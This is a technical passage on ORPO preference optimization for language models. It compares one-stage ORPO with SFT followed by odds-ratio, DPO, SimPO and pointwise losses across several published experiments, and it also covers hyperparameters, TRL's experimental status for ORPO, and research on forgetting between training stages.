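The team trained with ORPO on 7,000 preference pairs, without a separate SFT stage. Training took 1.3 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 42 GPU-hours. In its announcement, Hugging Face describes the resulting model as very strong on chat benchmarks such as IFEval. This shows that ORPO can turn a large pretrained model into a usable assistant with very little data and computation.

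The result from training on Argilla's Capybara pairs is weaker evidence for the penalty, because the data should also work well for plain imitation. Argilla built the pairs from Capybara, a dataset of conversations made for SFT, by adding new models' responses to the final turn and having GPT-4 rank them. Running SFT on the same 7,000 chosen responses would show how much the rejected ones added, and it would take little compute at this scale.

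By the end of March 2024, developers could already use ORPO in three popular training tools: LLaMA-Factory, Axolotl and TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training. *ORPO Trainer*, an older page of the TRL documentation, shows the method being imported from the main package, alongside the other trainers.

TRL still includes ORPO, but the library's developers have since moved it to an experimental section, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announces the library's first stable version, gives ORPO as the example of an experimental method. The stable section includes SFT, DPO, reward modelling and two reinforcement learning methods. Experimental methods can change without the usual compatibility guarantees, and whether one moves to the stable section depends on how heavily people use it relative to the effort of maintaining it.

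The experimental label suggests that demand for ORPO is modest relative to the work of maintaining it. It doesn't indicate how well ORPO works, since the developers also moved PPO, one of the most influential methods in the field. The announcement named KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, among the next candidates for promotion, but not ORPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation now lists KTO without the experimental label, while ORPO still has it.

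Developers who want to reproduce the original results should check their settings against the ORPO paper's appendix, which gives ten epochs, a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and a cosine schedule. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* cites the same appendix but lists five epochs, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and an inverse-square-root schedule. The "beta" of 0.1 in the Hugging Face configuration is the paper's weight $\lambda$.

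## Independent comparisons of one-stage and two-stage training

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one model on one dataset with each method and found that the odds-ratio loss works about as well as DPO after a separate SFT stage, but much less well when merged with SFT, as in ORPO. Their results suggest this is because the SFT term in ORPO's combined loss outweighs most of the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

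### Five recipes on the same data

All the runs began with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and used only UltraFeedback. SFT trained on the chosen responses and the preference losses trained on the pairs, so no recipe had the advantage of extra data, as Zephyr did in the original ORPO comparison. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters for each recipe and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

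| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncontrolled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| One-stage ORPO | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then odds-ratio loss alone | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

Adding the penalty to imitation roughly doubled the length-controlled score, from 6.7 to 14.8. This is better evidence for the penalty than the original paper offers, but the SFT model trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, while one-stage ORPO did best with two epochs at $10^{-5}$. Some of the gain may come from this extra imitation, but probably not all of it, because the best $\lambda$ was 1.0, the largest of the four values tried. If extra imitation explained the whole gain, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 should have done about as well, since it had the same choice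 of learning rates and epochs.

Separating the stages added even more, raising the score from 14.8 to 24.1. Longer training can't explain this gain. The two-stage recipe processed three responses per pair, the chosen one twice and the rejected one once, over one epoch of SFT and one of preference training. One-stage ORPO processed four over its two epochs. One-stage ORPO was also tuned more, with 24 combinations of learning rate, $\lambda$ and epochs, compared with three learning rates for the odds-ratio loss alone.

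The odds-ratio loss and DPO perform similarly. The odds-ratio loss is 0.7 points higher on the length-controlled score, where each figure has a standard error of nearly a point, and about two points lower on each of the other two measures.

### Where the gain came from

The large gain appeared only when Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term from the second stage. The run with SFT followed by the full ORPO loss scored slightly below one-stage ORPO, so a separate SFT stage does not explain the improvement by itself.

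The gradient weights from the derivation of the loss suggest why. For the example pair used there, the odds-ratio loss alone has weights of 0.48 (chosen) and 0.38 (rejected), and the SFT term adds 1 to the first. The next table sets the ratio of the two weights beside the score for each loss used after SFT, taking $\lambda$ as 1 where it applies. It includes ASFT, the one-stage method that scores each response separately:

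| Loss in the second stage | Rejected weight divided by chosen weight | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Full ASFT | 0.13 | 11.4 |
| Full ORPO | 0.26 | 13.4 |
| ASFT without its SFT term | 0.25 | 16.4 |
| Odds-ratio loss alone | 0.79 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 1.00 | 23.4 |

The ratios come from the formulas and apply to a single pair, so their match with the scores is only suggestive. The match does fit the earlier cosine condition. For gradients of equal length, removing the SFT term raises the limit from 0.26 to 0.79, so many more pairs should satisfy the condition.

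The learning rates complicate this comparison. When applied after SFT, the full ORPO loss did best at $10^{-6}$, which was the highest rate tried and a tenth of the rate for the one-stage run, so a higher rate might have improved its score. The odds-ratio loss alone did best at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the lowest rate tried.

The comparison shows that the extra imitation in ORPO's loss did more harm than good once the model had been through SFT. It doesn't show that imitation is useless in the second stage, because the odds-ratio loss itself contains an imitation term.

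### Raising lambda on a reasoning model

If the balance between imitation and contrast is what matters, ORPO with a very large $\lambda$ should behave like the odds-ratio loss alone. A study of reasoning models tested this. Such models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, wanted to shorten them. (Their first author is not the Hong who developed ORPO.)

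They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each training problem 16 times and kept the problems it always got right. The shortest answer became the chosen response and the longest became the rejected one. Each method then trained on only 400 pairs. The study presents its own method, Length Controlled Preference Optimization, as a new loss, but the formula is ORPO's odds-ratio loss without the SFT term. The table shows accuracy and average answer length:

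| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| SFT on shortest answers | 91.0 | 3,844 | 89.4 | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0 | 2,823 | 92.8 | 1,059 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 91.2 | 3,137 | 91.4 | 988 |
| Odds-ratio loss alone | 91.4 | 2,033 | 93.0 | 796 |

On MATH-500, ORPO shortened the answers by 26%, compared with 9% for SFT and 52% for the odds-ratio loss alone. The differences in accuracy were too small to distinguish the methods, since each accuracy has a standard error of more than a point. On the easier GSM8K problems, SFT shortened answers almost as much as the odds-ratio loss did, but reduced accuracy by 2.4 points.

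Hong, Liu and colleagues then trained ORPO with ten values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100. The results kept improving as $\lambda$ grew, and approached those of the odds-ratio loss alone once $\lambda$ passed about 10. This is roughly what one would expect from the gradient weights. For the example pair, the ratio of the rejected response's weight to the chosen response's is 0.07 at $\lambda = 0.2$, 0.26 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.66 at $\lambda = 10$, compared with 0.79 for the odds-ratio loss alone.

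They argue that the contrast fades once the chosen response is clearly more likely than the rejected one, after which the SFT term determines almost the whole update. That is right, but their derivation overstates the problem. It requires the *product* of a thousand token probabilities to exceed 0.993 before SFT converges, whereas the formula they start from uses the geometric mean.

The findings on $\lambda$ may not apply to ORPO's intended use. This model already reasoned well and had written the chosen answers itself, so it could learn little from imitating them except brevity. A pretrained model that can't yet follow instructions needs the SFT term much more, and a $\lambda$ of 10 could be too high. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried no value above 1.0 in their one-stage runs. That value worked best, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap to two-stage training.

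### ORPO in the SimPO comparison

An earlier comparison had already put ORPO behind DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tested nine preference methods on four starting models. Two of these were pretrained models that had been through SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and they then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. The other two were finished chat models. For those, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model itself and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and worst. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

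| Starting model | Before | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 8.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

ORPO's developers designed it to start from a pretrained model, but Meng and colleagues obtained these scores by starting it from the same SFT models as the other methods. They did this to make the comparison fair, and they report that it worked better than starting from the pretrained models. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no such benefit for the full ORPO loss. The data may explain the difference, because Meng and colleagues' SFT models had also been trained on UltraChat, which a run on UltraFeedback alone would have missed.

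ORPO did worst relative to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it added 2.5 points and DPO added 14.3. This model was the strongest of the four, and the chosen responses were its own best answers, so the SFT term could only teach it to produce such answers more often.

The results for the other methods in the study are consistent with this. Four of the nine losses, including ORPO's, contain an SFT term. With both Llama models, all four scored below all five losses without one. On the SFT model, the highest score with an SFT term was 12.3 and the lowest without one was 14.2. On the chat model, these scores were 31.3 and 33.1. With the Mistral models, the two groups' scores overlap.

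None of the four losses with an SFT term uses a reference model, so the lack of a reference model, rather than the SFT term, could explain their lower scores. SimPO is a counterexample, since it has neither and scored highest on all four models. However, the researchers developed SimPO themselves and may have given it more attention than the baselines, even if they tuned those carefully.

### Tuning beta and comparing eight losses

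Gorbatovski and colleagues next tuned the $\beta$ they had added to the odds-ratio loss. This raised ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points with the 8B model, and its win rate at summarising Reddit posts by 7.0 points with a 3B model. ASFT gained 8.27 and 43.4 points on the same two tests. Developers normally tune $\beta$ for DPO, so earlier comparisons had left out a useful adjustment for ORPO.

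They then compared eight losses in the same two-stage setup, with SFT on UltraChat followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. Four of the losses are pairwise, like ORPO, and four are pointwise, like ASFT. Among the pairwise losses, only IPO is new here. It is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the two scores. The other pointwise losses are NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, which all use DPO's score, the change relative to the reference model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

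| Loss | Type | Score based on | Best setting | Mean of three best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | Odds | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Reference ratio | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Likelihood | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | Pairwise | Reference ratio | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 23.19 | 22.75 |
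| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Odds | 20.82 | 20.26 |

"ORPO" in this table means the odds-ratio loss alone, applied after SFT and with a tuned $\beta$. This version performs about as well as SimPO, although SimPO beat ORPO by about ten points in the earlier study, on a similar model and the same datasets. ORPO's use of odds therefore probably did not cause its lower score in that study.

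ORPO's first place deserves little weight. The scores of its three best settings vary more than those of any other loss, and their mean is the lowest in the pairwise group. The search also covered at least 24 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for ORPO, but only seven for SimPO on this model, and a larger search tends to produce a higher best score by chance. Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that losses with a reference model are generally more stable across settings, although their best scores are no higher.

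Whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than the type of score it used. The pairwise losses led the pointwise ones by 5.1 points on average. Odds ranked first among the pairwise losses and last among the pointwise ones, so they had no consistent effect. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest gap on each of the four measures for the 8B model. The $p$-value for each measure is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. One of the measures was MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5 as the judge, so the pattern does not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. Mistral-7B showed the same separation.

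With the 3B model, the differences between losses mostly disappeared. After training on UltraFeedback, the model scored between 10.3 and 11.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with all eight losses. On summarisation, SFT alone won 35.6% of comparisons, ORPO 90.2% and DPO 91.2%. ASFT, at 87.2%, was the only loss clearly below the others.

Answers to mathematics problems can be scored without a judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on step-by-step solutions and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks. The 14B model scored 24.0% with SFT and 32.8% with either ORPO or DPO. The 7B model scored 22.2% with SFT, 29.7% with ORPO and 30.2% with DPO. These results show that preference training can improve mathematics considerably without an explicit SFT term in the second stage, although DPO after SFT lowered accuracy on GSM8K in the experiments described earlier. No run kept the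 SFT term, so the results don't show whether it would have helped further.

Another experiment replaced the pairwise loss with a pointwise one and kept the score the same, which makes it the cleanest test of the difference between the two losses. On the 14B model, this change lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 30.8% with the odds score, from 31.6% to 29.2% with the score from a method called AlphaPO, and from 28.4% to 27.5% with the score from another variant of DPO. On the 7B model, every drop was below one point.

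### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias, the average score that a model gives to all responses to a prompt. Raising both scores in a pair by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so training can reduce a pointwise loss without improving the ranking.

In the example pair, the log odds are −0.54 for the chosen response and −1.37 for the rejected one. Adding 1 to both leaves ORPO's penalty at 0.361 but lowers ASFT's from 1.23 to 1.01. They argue that pointwise training uses some of the model's limited capacity on shifts like this, leaving less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The gap should be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity for both jobs on easy tasks and can do neither well on very hard ones.

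They tested the idea with a tiny neural network that scored 2,000 artificial pairs. When they added a constant to the scores for half of the prompts, the pointwise losses removed more of this bias than the pairwise ones. With three hidden units, the pointwise losses ranked pairs less accurately. The difference in accuracy was unclear with one unit and vanished with more than four. Without the added bias, all the losses did equally well.

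The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear how much it matters in a language model. Gorbatovski and colleagues classify summarisation as easy, and UltraFeedback as hard for a 3B model and intermediate for an 8B one, apparently from the same results they want to explain. Fixing the difficulty of several tasks in advance would make a stronger test. ASFT's low score may also have a simpler cause. Its push on the chosen response never fades, so the model keeps learning to imitate that response long after the ranking is right, as it does with the full ORPO loss. This would not explain the other three pointwise losses.

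### How much SFT the first stage needs

A separate SFT stage would add substantial training if it needed as much data as most recipes use. To measure how much it needs, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 conversations and then applied each preference loss. With 5–10% of the conversations, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of them.

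Losses without a reference model performed poorly when training data was scarce. With 1–5% of the data, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did better than the other methods, and at 3% even ASFT beat ORPO. The odds-ratio loss alone does little to keep the chosen response likely, so it probably depends more on a good starting model.

A short SFT stage on 10% of UltraChat uses about 20,800 conversations, compared with about 122,000 responses in the UltraFeedback pairs. It adds perhaps a sixth to the number of responses processed, or somewhat more to the computation, since conversations can have several turns. The second stage still needs no reference model, so separating the stages keeps most of ORPO's saving. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which also needs no reference model, reduced running time by about 20% and memory per GPU by about 10% compared with DPO. These reductions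 are close to what counting forward and backward passes predicts and much smaller than the 56% reduction in the ORPO paper.

For some tasks, preference training can work without SFT. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone and 90.05% with nine epochs of SFT followed by DPO. They ran each recipe once and treat the differences as descriptive.

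The near tie has a mathematical explanation. When only two labels are possible, let $z$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The probability of the right label is then $\sigma(z)$. DPO as Feng and Yang write it has no reference model, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

They are identical at $\beta = 1$. The rejected response adds no information here because the right label determines the wrong one. But a good open-ended answer does not determine which bad answer the dataset pairs with it.

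### Whether the second stage erases the first

The main argument for merging the stages is that a model may forget what it learned in the first stage during the second. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with a proof and experiments.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter. Its SFT loss is the square of the parameter's distance from 0, and its preference loss is the square of the distance from 2. The sum of the two losses is lowest at 1, where it is 2. Training on SFT first and then on preferences, for long enough, ends at 2, where the sum is 4. More training in the second stage cannot help, because that stage minimizes only the preference loss.

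Fernando and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified language model. For some datasets, sequential training leaves the combined loss at least a constant above its best possible value, however long both stages last. They also analyse ALRIGHT, an alternative that randomly chooses before each update whether to train on SFT data or preference pairs. Its gap to the optimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T / \sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of updates.

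One set of experiments trained Llama-3-8B on preferences from HH-RLHF and on a separate set of instruction-following answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the model's answers with responses from HH-RLHF's test data. Sequentially trained models won 57–66% of these comparisons, while jointly trained models won 82–88%, whether the training summed the two losses or alternated between them.

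A difference in training data may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that separate stages work better. Fernando and colleagues used unrelated datasets for the two stages, and they attribute forgetting partly to this change of data. In the matched comparison on UltraFeedback, the SFT examples were the chosen responses from the same pairs used in the second stage. The second stage therefore reused those responses and trained the model to prefer them to the rejected ones.

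The order of the stages also matters. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual recipe. The runs with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, used the same order as the proof, and the final models favoured the SFT objective even after five epochs of DPO and one of SFT. This is good evidence that the last stage tends to dominate. Preference training usually comes last, so a preference test such as AlpacaEval 2 may not show what the model has forgotten from SFT.

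Joint training on two datasets also adds overhead that ORPO avoids. Summing the losses increased running time by up to 58%, because each update had to process a batch from both datasets. Alternating between the losses removed most of this overhead. ORPO calculates its SFT term from the chosen response's log-probabilities, which the odds-ratio loss already uses. However, Fernando and colleagues point out that ORPO restricts developers to a single dataset for both SFT and preference training.

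Later work on forgetting offers some support to each side. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) warns that SFT followed by RLHF or DPO can make forgetting worse, and lists joint training among the proposed remedies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on new tasks and finds that SFT causes severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning can reach high performance with little forgetting. It recommends training on responses the model generates itself, and suggests that sampling new responses at the start of each epoch may be enough. ORPO usually trains a model to imitate other models' responses throughout. Merging the stages may protect what the model learned from those responses, but could also prolong the kind of training that most erodes its earlier abilities.
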